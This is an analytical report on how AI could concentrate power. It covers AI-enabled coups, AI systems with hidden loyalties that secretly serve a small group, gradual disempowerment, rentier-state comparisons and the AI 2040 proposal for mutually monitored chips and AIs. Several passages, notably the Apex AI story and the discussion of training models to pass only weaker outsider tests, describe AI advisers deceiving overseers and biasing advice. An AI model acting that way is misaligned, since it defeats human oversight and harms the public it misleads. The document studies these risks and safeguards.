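Money has also gone to more than one company. According to AI Futures Project, the scenario's leading company reached $55 billion in annualised revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion by 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion annualised, and its market value was roughly $2.2 trillion in early December. The forecast was roughly right about the top company's value, but it was wrong that the company would have no equal, since OpenAI also had close to $50 billion in annualised revenue.

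These figures describe models that the public can use, while OpenBrain's advantage comes from models it keeps secret. The reader who doubted that anyone was ahead also guessed that customers were getting the best coding models only about a month after the companies had them. If so, companies were much less secretive in early 2026 than in the scenario's 2027. That could change quickly, since OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned.

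A small lead could also grow. In August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, but its AIs speed up research 10-fold and OpenBrain's 25-fold. In two months, OpenBrain does the equivalent of 50 months of ordinary research and DeepCent does 20. So evidence that companies are close while people do most of the research doesn't show that they would stay close once AIs do most of it.

If the companies did stay close, the slowdown ending would be harder to reach. OpenBrain can pause partly because its American rivals are months behind and the President can merge them into its project. With four equal companies, one that paused alone would fall behind almost immediately, so the government would have to stop all four at once. A close race would make rule by one company less likely, but would also give every company a stronger reason to ignore a warning about its own equivalent of Agent-4.

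### Whether the public would be so passive

The public in the story dislikes AI but rarely changes what happens. By July 2027, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve. The government responds with job training and unemployment insurance but continues the AI race. Public anger matters most in October, when it helps persuade the committee to slow down in the second ending. A year later, a peace deal and generous payments have calmed most people, and voters let the unelected committee keep control of the AIs.

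AI 2027 may underestimate how much people can do before AI makes them economically unnecessary. Workers could strike, voters could make AI the main issue in an election, and states could pass their own laws. In 2026, when jobs were still plentiful, advocacy groups were already suing AI companies, and most Americans in one survey wanted the public to own half of them. Nobody in the scenario organises anything on that scale, although the threat they face is much greater.

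But public opposition doesn't automatically give the public control. Sanders's bill had not passed by December 2026 despite that support, and the companies and the White House made the year's main decisions about pausing or releasing models. In the story, the public also has to act without knowing what the best models can do, and has only a few months between the leak and the point when the AIs can no longer be stopped. Earlier disclosure would give people more time, so the secrecy around Agent-2 may matter more than the committee's later rules.

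## How a small group could use AI to take power

In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee gets most of its power from a president who merges the AI companies. *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, is instead about people who take power without anyone's permission. It examines how AI could help one person or a small group seize power illegitimately (a "power grab"), even in an established democracy.

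### Why plotters have needed other people

Davidson describes two kinds of coup in episode 46 of the AI risk podcast AXRP (2025). In a military coup, officers use their troops to overthrow the government. In an executive coup, a head of state who took office legally removes the checks on that office one at a time, such as by filling the courts with loyalists. Venezuela, for example, had been a democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Military coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Executive coups are rare there too, but Davidson thinks they are a more realistic danger.

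Both kinds of plotter depend on people who could refuse to help. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect other soldiers to be too, so a president who wanted to rule by force would struggle to find troops willing to help. Plotters also need cooperation after they win. In Ghana, one military government was so unpopular that the officers handed power back to a more democratic government.

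But a coup doesn't need the active support of most soldiers. 80,000 Hours notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and that only ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. Davidson cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* argues that soldiers don't want to fight each other, so they try to end up on the winning side. A small force can therefore win if everyone else believes that it already has. By the same logic, 10% of the machines in an automated army might be enough for a coup, even if the other 90% stayed out of it.

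Governments have also had practical reasons to keep their citizens healthy, educated and free. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that this helped democracy spread during the Industrial Revolution, because countries with educated and free populations had an advantage. He expects AI to reverse this. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. A leader who could use AI instead of workers would have far fewer people to persuade, and fewer who might warn the public.

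*AI-Enabled Coups* names three risk factors: AI workers loyal to an institution's leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

### AI that obeys one leader

Heads of state are best placed to exploit AI that obeys one person, because they can demand it openly. A president could argue that military robots should follow the commander-in-chief, as drones already do, and could push this through during a crisis with China. Davidson thinks current American law might allow it. The framers of the Constitution clearly meant to limit the president's control of the army, but they wrote no rules for robot armies.

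This would remove the check of soldiers and officials refusing orders. A court could still rule against the president, but the president would command the machines that enforce rulings. Davidson thinks this risk factor alone could be enough for an executive coup. The president would not need secret technology or brilliant advice, and might never have to fire on anyone once protests clearly could not succeed.

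Military officers could try something similar with the machines under their command, though they would still need other commanders to join in or stand aside. Davidson suspects that the people who buy and set up the software would have a better opportunity than the officers who use it.

Obedient AI could let company executives act without their staff's cooperation. In 2023, OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive by threatening to leave. Employees could use the same threat against a chief executive who planned to misuse the company's AI, but only if the company still needed them.

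### AI with hidden loyalties

An AI with a hidden loyalty would do its job normally while secretly serving a person or small group. Executives and senior technical staff at AI companies are best placed to create one, because they train the models that governments and armies will use. Foreign agents or officials with access to a developer might also try. The loyalty could spread if the AI helped build later models.

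Hidden loyalties remove a check on power, because legislators, military buyers and the company's other employees cannot object to an arrangement they don't know about.

Researchers have already trained models to have hidden objectives, but according to 80,000 Hours these are basic and easy to detect. Davidson sees serious obstacles for a company that tried to give its models hidden objectives. Somebody could invent a better test years later and use it on an old model. Armed forces would probably run hundreds of specialised systems rather than put one general model in charge of every weapon, and they already look for foreign sabotage. A president who openly demands loyal AI doesn't need to avoid detection, which is a good reason to worry more about presidents than about companies.

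### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

An AI company has exclusive access to each new model until it releases the model or gives someone else access. A head of state would have to take over part of the development process to get the same advantage. Military officers could have this advantage if they ran a classified project.

Exclusive access to advanced AI weakens everyone who would normally resist a power grab. Opposition parties, courts and rival companies can usually work out what an ambitious leader is doing and respond. They might fail if the leader had much better advice, more persuasive messages and thousands of AI analysts.

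The evidence that AI could provide this help is uneven. In an experiment that surprised Davidson, University of Zurich researchers had AI argue with people on Reddit. He recalled that the AI was about as persuasive as the top 1% of human commenters. This is weak evidence, because the researchers did not tell people they were arguing with an AI and the interviewer, Daniel Filan, expected the study to remain unpublished. Davidson expected AI to get good at political strategy later than at coding, because developers can check whether code works much more easily than whether a political plan does.

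He is unsure whether exclusive access would be enough without loyal AI in the government or army. The leader might best use it to get advice on how to have loyal systems installed there. A group with superintelligence might instead build its own weapons, but that depends on much more speculative claims about what AI could do.

80,000 Hours warns that a company or country with a large lead in AI could also use hacking to disable many military systems at once or turn them against their owners. This seems less far-fetched now that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have broken into other organisations' systems, as they did in 2026, though an army's weapons are probably much better protected.

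### The Apex AI story

Hadshar also wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of extreme power concentration, which includes a story about how these risks could combine. The story is an illustration with invented companies and no assigned probability.

In 2029 an American company called Apex AI builds an AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Its competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government fears losing to China, so it puts all American AI development into a classified programme, Project Fortress, under a nine-member Oversight Council. Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

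Competition no longer works as a check at this point, because no American developer remains outside the project. Secrecy also makes it hard for the press and most of Congress to see what the council is doing. Keeping several separate, regulated projects would have preserved competition, and regular reports to Congress would have reduced the secrecy. The council also makes the simpler mistake of letting Apex supply the tools that the other six members need to supervise Apex. It could have required a different company to provide them.

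By 2032, AI companies pay most federal taxes and unemployment is rising. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers, and only people with connections to it or to the big AI companies can use the best models. Citizens can still vote, but the government no longer depends on their work or taxes, and nobody outside this circle can match the council's analysis. If Congress, the courts and independent auditors had used equally good models, they could have checked the council's claims.

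Apex wants to merge with Paradox AI, and together they would control 60% of the compute used to train and run American AI. The president proposes to block the merger. If regulators measured the market by compute, the merged company alone would add 60² = 3,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market. Under the guidelines in force in 2026, regulators would presume the merger illegal unless one of the companies was tiny.

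The president probably has the law on their side but gives up anyway. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would cause economic collapse and let China overtake the United States. These models run on Apex's technology and are secretly biased towards Apex, but less advanced models cannot find evidence of this. Voters' own AI advisers, which mostly come from Apex or Paradox, tell those who ask that the merger is good for the country.

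An audit for hidden loyalties before the council began using Apex's systems might have prevented this. The auditors would have needed full access and AI about as capable as Apex's. The president could also have asked for a second forecast from a model that neither company had trained.

By 2035 the two companies' executives could seize the council openly, but they don't need to, because their AI already drafts most proposals, evaluates the options and decides what information other members receive. It also filters the news, so hardly anyone can tell how much power the executives have. No check on their power still works, and any safeguard would have had to take effect years earlier.

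The story is least convincing about China. Chinese developers are only months behind Apex in 2029, but by 2035 the American economy has tripled and all other economies have stagnated. The story doesn't explain what happened to China's AI. If China had kept up, its government would have had capable models and a strong motive to expose Apex, although Americans might not have believed the accusations.

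### Safeguards and how many are in force

Published rules for a model's behaviour let outsiders see what the model is supposed to do. If an executive ordered staff to train it differently, the staff would know that something was wrong. Auditors can check whether the model has goals that the published rules leave out by testing it in many situations, studying its inner workings and looking through its training data.

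Shared access gives other people AI good enough to spot a power grab and resist it. 80,000 Hours suggests releasing the best capabilities widely when this is safe, and otherwise giving them to several trusted institutions, such as Congress and independent auditors. Limits on internal use would stop an executive from secretly using thousands of copies of a model for a private political project. Davidson wants someone to monitor all large uses of compute inside companies and the government, which would also help catch AI systems acting on their own.

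Finally, developers could train AI to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power. This comes closest to replacing the check that soldiers and officials provide today. Davidson would add a second safeguard by having the armed forces use AI from two companies, so that one company's AI could shut down a robot controlled by the other's. A plotter would then need hidden loyalties in both companies' AI.

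| Safeguard | Situation in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Published rules for model behaviour | OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs voluntarily. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but not the rules they train models to follow. |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | No American law requires them. The White House Accord calls for an outside auditor, but nobody can enforce it. |
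| Shared access to strong capabilities | Developers can volunteer models for federal vetting. No law gives Congress or the courts equal access. |
| Limits on internal use | SB 53 requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from internal use, but sets no limit on what executives may ask a model to do. |
| AI that refuses to help with illegal seizures | Anthropic's published constitution for Claude requires this. No American law does. |

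SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, so it may not cover a group taking over the government without bloodshed. Federal vetting has a different weakness, since it gives the executive branch early access to the models being vetted, and an executive coup would start in that branch.

Anthropic addresses the argument about cooperation in the constitution it published in January 2026. It asks Claude to act like a soldier or official who refuses to take part in an illegitimate power grab, even if the request comes from Anthropic itself. The commitment is useful, but outsiders can't be sure Claude would keep it under pressure, and the constitution doesn't fully apply to some of Anthropic's specialised models.

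A government may also refuse such limits, as the Department of Defense did in its dispute with Anthropic. Stead and Hobbs call that dispute a warning shot. The department demanded to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", which on paper excludes a coup, but in a crisis the president's own lawyers would be the first to say what was lawful.

It is also hard to decide what a law-abiding AI should do when the law is unclear. Filan pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain, so strict obedience to the law could prevent good changes as well as bad ones. Davidson agreed that this was a problem. Whoever programs an automated army has to decide in advance which side it would take in a constitutional crisis, and even a decision to do nothing helps one side. He suggested that the AI could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges acted in good faith. Without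 that condition, judges who had joined the plot could authorise it.

Some safeguards against a power grab by one group can help another group seize power. Closer government supervision, for example, makes a power grab by a company harder but gives officials more control over AI. 80,000 Hours also worries that publicity about the risk could inspire ambitious people to try to seize power, or lead them to do so before someone else does. It therefore prefers measures that are hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency.

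### Close rivals

If several companies have equally good AI, none has exclusive access, and each can examine the others' models. The leading American companies were nearly level in early 2026. 80,000 Hours accepts that power may stay distributed if AI that does AI research speeds up progress only a little.

Davidson thinks even two separate developers would provide much of the protection. But close rivals are a much weaker defence against a head of state. A president can decide whom the army's robots obey without having better AI than everyone else, and no competitor can install its own software on them. Companies competing for government contracts might also find it hard to refuse a president who wanted AI without safeguards. When Anthropic refused the Department of Defense's terms, the department turned to OpenAI.

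Filan asked why arms manufacturers have never used their own weapons to take over a country. Davidson replied that they would need soldiers to operate the weapons, and that armies buy from many suppliers. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and having many suppliers would no longer be a protection if one company's AI designed or ran most of the equipment.

### Slow armies

Armed forces may take many years to hand important work to AI. AI accounts for roughly 1% of the American defence budget, according to Rodriguez's summary of an interview with Paul Scharre, a former soldier who studies military technology. Scharre thinks the United States and China are competing mainly to get their militaries to adopt AI successfully. He expects adoption to be fastest in cyberwarfare, where machines don't have to move troops or supplies.

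80,000 Hours replies that competition or the threat of war could rush armies into using systems they haven't tested properly. It cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that gives a 30% chance that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. Even if one does, a single weapon is a long way from an army that can operate without soldiers. Slow adoption therefore makes a military takeover unlikely in the next few years and gives legislators time to decide whom the machines should obey, but it doesn't remove the danger later on.

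### Plotters who cannot trust their AI

An AI that can deceive everyone else might also be deceiving the plotters. Filan suggested that this risk could deter company executives, who already have comfortable lives. Even if they were 95% sure of their AI's loyalty, they would be accepting a 5% chance of handing power to an AI with its own goals.

Davidson was not convinced, because a company could keep its best tests secret and train the AI to pass only the weaker ones that outsiders use. He also expects deliberate hidden loyalties to become possible before AI can deceive its developers on its own, because a company could put huge amounts of research into them. A company that had already decided its AI was safe enough to sell might also see little extra danger in making it loyal.

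But he conceded part of Filan's point. Executives planning a coup would want to get their AI into the armed forces before a competitor did, but fear of losing control of it could hold them back. This deterrent would weaken as developers got better at making AI do what they want. The same progress reduces the risk of AI takeover, but it also makes AI more dependable for a would-be dictator.

### How likely a power grab is

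Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, roughly the same as his figure for AI takeover. He calls the number "very made up" and gives no date for it.

He thinks it is fairly likely that only a few companies will develop superintelligence, and that their leaders or the government will use it to gain at least some extra influence. He is more doubtful about two further steps, and suggests a 40% chance for each. First, someone would have to decide to do something outrageous, such as giving an AI a hidden loyalty, before the world had put good safeguards in place. Second, the plan would then have to work.

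0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

To get from 16% to his 10%, the other conditions together would need a probability of about 63%. Small changes to these guesses change the total a lot. It would be under 6% if the two doubtful steps had a 30% chance each, and about 16% if they had a 50% chance each.

Davidson wondered whether the estimate should be higher, because a company and a head of state could each attempt a coup. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9² = 19%. That is probably too high, since the two kinds of coup share many causes and the same safeguards could block both.

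80,000 Hours gives no overall probability of extreme power concentration, but considers it likely enough to be among the world's most pressing problems. Hadshar helped write both that assessment and *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two are not independent. History also provides little basis for an estimate. Companies have helped overthrow governments in poor countries, as American fruit companies did in the "banana republics", but none has ever taken over a rich democracy.

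Davidson is more worried about countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia. Their leaders have weakened the courts, legislatures and press that might stop them from filling the state with loyal AI. Other countries could refuse to sell them the technology, but he thinks this would only delay the problem, because China will eventually build powerful AI itself and could sell it to other autocracies.

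## How people could lose influence without anyone seizing power

AI makes a coup easier because plotters no longer need soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could also lose their influence without any plot, as institutions stop needing their help. Companies would automate to cut costs, and officials would use AI because it did better work than their staff. Each decision might be sensible, but together they could leave humanity permanently unable to steer its own institutions.

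People keep institutions working for them partly by explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have a less visible influence because no economy, culture or state has ever been able to run without them, so none could neglect them completely. A king who let his peasants starve would soon lose his harvest and his army. This influence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

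AI could end people's influence just by becoming cheaper or better than them at one task after another, even if it never rebels or becomes superintelligent.

### The economy, culture and the state

People influence what an economy produces by working, spending and investing. A firm that keeps human staff while its rivals automate has higher costs, so even an employer who likes his workers may have to replace them. Managers and investors later face the same pressure because they decide more slowly than AI. Workers who lose their wages also lose influence as customers. If wages fell from 60% of income to 20%, people who live on wages could buy at most a fifth of what the economy produced. They might still live well, because a small share of a huge economy can be a lot of money, but businesses would have less reason to care what they wanted.

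Songs, beliefs and political ideas have so far needed people to create them and pass them on. That limited how harmful they could become, because a belief that ruined everyone who held it would leave no one to spread it. AI systems can now write articles, recommend them and summarise them for other AI systems, so ideas can spread with less human help. AI can also exploit human weaknesses. An AI companion that never gets bored or angry may draw someone away from their friends, and a company that earns money from attention has an incentive to make the companion more appealing.

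A government needs far fewer taxpayers, police officers and clerks if it gets its money from AI companies, polices the streets with drones and uses software to decide benefit claims. Elections could continue, but laws might become so complicated that neither voters nor legislators could understand them without AI. Protest could also become less effective. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho cites research showing that Chinese local governments responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, which helped to quell it.

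### How a loss in one system weakens the others

People often use one institution to correct another. Suppose AI has pushed wages down and voters want to tax the companies responsible. In the past, a union could fund a campaign for such a tax from its members' dues, newspapers could investigate the companies, and ministers had a reason to compromise because a long strike would reduce tax revenue. If few people have jobs, the union has little money and a strike costs the government almost nothing. If most people get their news from AI assistants, the companies they want to tax may also influence what they read about the tax.

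Redistribution has a similar weakness. Taxes on AI companies can fund payments to replace lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this shifts the whole burden onto the state. People once needed by both their employers and their government would depend on the government alone, at a time when it needed them less.

AI that reliably follows instructions would not solve this problem, because an AI that helps a company replace its staff, or helps a ministry answer complaints without reading them, is doing what its user wants. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose remedies for society as well as for individual AI systems. They want governments to measure how much economic activity and decision-making AI has taken over, keep people in certain important roles, tax income from AI, and give citizens better tools for taking part in politics. They also call for research on how to keep whole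 institutions serving people. The measurements would be cheap and useful. Keeping people in important roles would be harder, because a country that insisted on slower human decisions could lose business to one that didn't.

### AI income and oil income

*The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) compares a state funded by AI to one funded by oil. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its money from a resource rather than from taxing its people's work. To keep that money coming in, its rulers need pipelines and ports, but they don't need good schools.

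Ordinary people would lose bargaining power if their government came to rely on AI companies for most of its revenue. Suppose a government raises 80% of its revenue from ordinary people and 20% from companies. If a tenth of those people stop working, it loses 8% of its revenue. If it instead raises 20% from ordinary people and 80% from four AI companies of equal size, it loses only 2% from the same strike, but 20% if one company moves abroad. A finance minister would then take the company's complaints much more seriously than the strikers'.

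Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the revenue of the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries came to rely that heavily on AI companies, it would be a sign that the problem had begun. This is a useful early warning, but a high share could also mean that a government was taxing AI to pay its citizens.

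They also respond to the argument that people will always want some services from other people. Most parents would rather have a human teacher, for example. But if educated workers no longer bring in revenue, governments have less reason to pay for schools, and parents without wages can't pay for them either. In the extreme case, mines, factories and data centres could mostly supply each other and the few people who own them.

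AI could weaken citizens' bargaining power more than oil has. Oil states still need engineers, police officers and civil servants, and they have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out or loses its value. AI could do all of those jobs and wouldn't run out. Drago and Laine want to keep people useful by spreading AI that helps them work rather than replaces them, and to make institutions more democratic while voters still have leverage. The competition that encourages firms to automate would work against the first remedy.

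### What oil has done to democracy

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. He found at least some support for three explanations. Governments with oil revenue can tax lightly and spend generously, so citizens demand less say in how they are governed. These governments can also afford more soldiers and police. And their countries can grow rich without the education and specialised jobs that help people organise.

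Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income rose. Countries with weak governments may depend on oil because they have built few other industries, in which case oil did not cause their lack of democracy.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined the same data in 2014 and found that the harm appeared from around the end of the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit, which later went to the governments that had nationalised their oil. This fits the idea that oil harms democracy when the money reaches the rulers, although other things changed in those years too. It also suggests that AI might have a different effect from oil, because if AI companies stay private and pay little tax, their owners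 may gain more power than officials do.

Oil may even help democracy in some countries. Thad Dunning argued in 2008 that rich people in very unequal countries have less to fear from voters if the government can pay for services with oil money instead of taxing the rich. This is little reassurance about AI, because the rich people with the most to fear from voters would be the ones who owned the AI that the money came from.

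Norway is the best-known success. Its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in early 2025, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. But Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study in which Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

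Drago and Laine find Norway's example discouraging, because few countries have institutions as good. It is more encouraging for the United States and Europe, where AI income would arrive in established democracies, as oil income did in Norway. However, Norway's example doesn't show what happens when citizens' work is worthless, because most Norwegian adults have jobs and more than two-thirds of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil.

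Oil-rich autocracies have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the early 1970s.

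This explanation supports the claim that citizens need leverage, but it also shows that labour is not the only kind. Drago and Laine reply that threats of revolt would work less well against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones, and that a ruler who gives in can always go back to repression.

### The comparison with indigenous societies

The closest precedent Carvalho gives is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. Colonial governments took their land and children and attacked their rituals, hunting and political institutions. Many communities could then neither keep up their old way of life nor find a good place in the new economy. Carvalho explores a similar collapse as an unlikely but extreme outcome, and gives no probability for it.

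One argument is that AI could destroy human skills by making them seem pointless. Google DeepMind's first AlphaCode performed about as well as the median participant in programming contests, and its 2023 successor beat 85% of participants. A teenager who hears this may decide not to learn programming. If enough others do the same, the program might beat 95% of the next generation without getting any better. Firms would then have more reason to automate, and young people would know fewer adults who had earned a living from their skills.

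The comparison has serious limits. Colonisers conquered people and took their land, while a programmer who loses her job to AI is still a citizen with a vote. Carvalho's essay also contains an encouraging counterexample. After DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated a champion at the board game Go in 2016, human players studied its moves and changed how they played. In 2023, a human beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses. But Go players still have human opponents and an audience, while a translator who improves by studying AI may still have no customers.

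Carvalho's main economic remedy is competition policy. Since the 1970s and 1980s, American regulators have mostly judged mergers by whether they harm consumers. He wants regulators to return to the older aim of limiting private power that could threaten democracy. In 1890 Senator John Sherman defended the first federal antitrust law by saying that Americans should not endure "a king over the production, transportation, and sale" of life's necessities.

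This would require new measures of concentration. Suppose an investor buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten companies worth $1 billion each. The investor controls companies worth $300 billion but has a financial claim on less than a third of that:

$100 billion × (0.51 + 0.51² + 0.51³) ≈ $90 billion

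If the companies all sell different things, these purchases don't change the Herfindahl-Hirschman index in any market. Carvalho therefore wants regulators to map who controls whom across the whole economy.

Such a policy could stop one AI company from dictating terms to its customers or to a government, but it would not make workers necessary again. Competing firms can all run without staff, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to be one of the main reasons they would. Carvalho accepts that elites could stop needing the public even if AI were cheap and many companies sold it.

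Carvalho therefore also proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its councils. Rich donors could not influence who got these seats, and ordinary citizens might defend ordinary people's interests. He thinks these legislators' lack of expertise would matter less once AI could supply it. But legislators who relied on AI would also depend on the company that built it.

### Whether a basic income would last

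Carvalho argues that elites who no longer needed workers would have no incentive to support a basic income. Drago and Laine expect most people to depend, at best, on the charity of the powerful. They add that a country that taxed AI to support its people could fall behind one that didn't.

Collecting the tax could be difficult too. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. While it sells cars and spends the profits on food, clothes and household staff, the government can tax the profits, the wages and the purchases. If the family converts the factory to make robots that farm its land and clean its house, it buys and sells almost nothing, so there are few profits, wages or purchases left to tax. A government could still tax the factory and the land themselves, as it taxes houses today, but whether it would want to is a bigger question.

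Trammell and Ho think this view may be too fatalistic, and point out that rich countries support the old and the disabled. They explain how such payments could continue even if the recipients couldn't threaten anyone. Today, if a rich person evades tax, the courts that force that person to comply are funded by other people's taxes. Each taxpayer keeps paying because the others would enforce the law against them too. Robot owners could make each other fund a basic income in the same way. But Trammell and Ho understand why people would want a stronger guarantee than continued cooperation among the wealthy.

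One can reply that pensioners are closely tied to workers, who have reasons beyond kindness to support them. Most pensioners once worked, and many have working children who would have to support them if the state did not. Younger voters also expect to grow old themselves. None of this would protect recipients in the same way if hardly anyone in their families had a job.

American welfare policy gives this reply some support. In 1996 Congress ended the federal guarantee of cash aid to poor families, many of them headed by single mothers, and set time limits on the payments, but it left retirement pensions alone. People with weaker ties to working voters lost more. But many supporters of the 1996 law backed it because they wanted the mothers to get jobs, and that reason would make no sense if there were no jobs.

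The Gulf monarchies are harder to explain if payments depend on the value of people's work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners are nearly nine in ten residents and do most of the work, yet citizens receive most of the benefits, so citizenship matters more there than economic usefulness. Rulers may also be buying the loyalty of the group most able to overthrow them. That loyalty would matter less if machines protected the rulers.

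There is no good evidence that a basic income must collapse once labour is worthless. If most voters depended on it and elections still decided who governed, they could vote to keep it. The danger is that voters might lose that power, because people who can't strike or fight would have fewer ways to defend elections.

### Who would be in control

Drago and Laine expect the owners of AI and the governments that tax them to gain power together. Carvalho thinks competition with China could lead the American government to finance, protect and partly merge with American AI companies until the state and the industry were indistinguishable. In both accounts, identifiable people benefit and could share power, even if they had little reason to.

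*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that owners and officials may lose control too. A chief executive might have the legal right to overrule her company's AI but lose money whenever she did. After a few expensive mistakes, her board would tell her to stop. The shareholders would understand the company even less than she did, and they would sell if profits fell. Everyone would keep their formal rights, but nobody could change the company's direction without losing out to a competitor. A president who relies on AI to compete with other countries could be in the same position.

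AI systems would then make most of the important decisions, but they wouldn't need to share a goal or want power. This differs from an AI takeover like the one in *AI 2027*, where Agent-5 deceives people to gain control. This loss of influence could also be harder to reverse than a dictatorship, because people who want change would have nobody in particular to remove.

These accounts also differ in how bad they expect the result to be. When a LessWrong reader objected that *The Intelligence Curse* seemed to avoid the risk of extinction, the reply was that catastrophes short of extinction were enough to justify its proposals. Kulveit and colleagues consider permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe in itself, and think people could eventually lose even the means to survive.

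### Whether people would put up with it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios because the people in them slide towards disaster without fighting back. He examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a 2025 scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI add up until society collapses. In his view, both include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that could slow or stop the process. For example, as people lose jobs and influence, they may form movements, elect different governments or refuse to use AI.

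People may also react before AI can do what they fear. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers withdraw their money because they wrongly believe the bank will fail, and so cause it to fail. If enough workers expect AI to take their jobs, they could strike, or governments could restrict the technology, years before full automation. He calls such a sudden break a "social singularity".

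This is a good reason to doubt any smooth path to disempowerment, and the public was already far from passive in 2026. But Jedlička overstates his case when he says *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out corrective feedback altogether. Kulveit and colleagues discuss how redistribution could compensate people for lost wages and explain why they think it might not be enough.

Opposition does not always slow automation, either. An employer who faces a long strike has an extra reason to buy machines. A government that fears unrest may buy more surveillance, as Chinese local governments did. Emotional attachment to AI and lock-in, both on Jedlička's own list of social forces, could also hasten the loss of influence. Lock-in occurs when a society relies on a technology so heavily that abandoning it becomes very expensive.

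The outcome may therefore depend on when people object. They have the most leverage while companies and officials still need them. But at that stage their losses would be small and AI's benefits obvious, so many might see no reason to protest until they had much less leverage.

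## AI 2040: Plan A, a proposal to slow down and spread power

People would have longer to defend their influence if AI improved more slowly. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments deliberately slow AI down. *AI 2040* calls this "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. American leaders make only good decisions, while other governments behave as the group thinks they really would, which includes cheating when it benefits them.

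*AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists six authors, including four of the five people who wrote *AI 2027*. The fifth, Scott Alexander, contributed some of the text and explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He supports the plan, though he says his opinions are his own.

### Four principles

The first principle is to gain time by preventing an intelligence explosion, in which AIs do the research that produces better AIs and each generation arrives faster than the last. AI would still improve every year, but at a pace people could follow.

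The second is to publish AI research. Companies would reveal how they train their models and what they are doing in their research clusters. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". Customers' conversations would stay private. Outsiders could then check what values a company was giving its AIs, which would make hidden loyalties much harder to create.

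The third principle is to spread AI widely. Kokotajlo said in his interview with Rodriguez and Cox that he expects this to follow from the first two. A company can stay ahead by knowing something its rivals don't or by using its AIs to speed up its own research. Publication removes the first advantage, and a ban on intelligence explosions removes most of the second. Other companies and countries can then catch up if they have enough compute.

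Finally, Plan A calls for progress to be reversible. Companies would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, the race would resume with far more compute than before. To prevent this, Plan A proposes destroying the new data centres if the deal collapses.

### How the two governments would check on each other

The American and Chinese governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. They start by taking joint control of the supply of new chips, which is possible because so few companies design and manufacture them. They then trace the existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and the governments can find many of the others through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. "AI 2040: Plan A" estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

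These chips go to secure data centres that both countries can inspect, with equipment that monitors what the chips do. Astral Codex Ten says this equipment would take one to two years to get ready. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first devices would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Existing companies continue to train and sell models, but the two governments set a shared ceiling on how capable the models can be, and raise it together. In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising it when AIs are about as good as the best human experts. These AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people.

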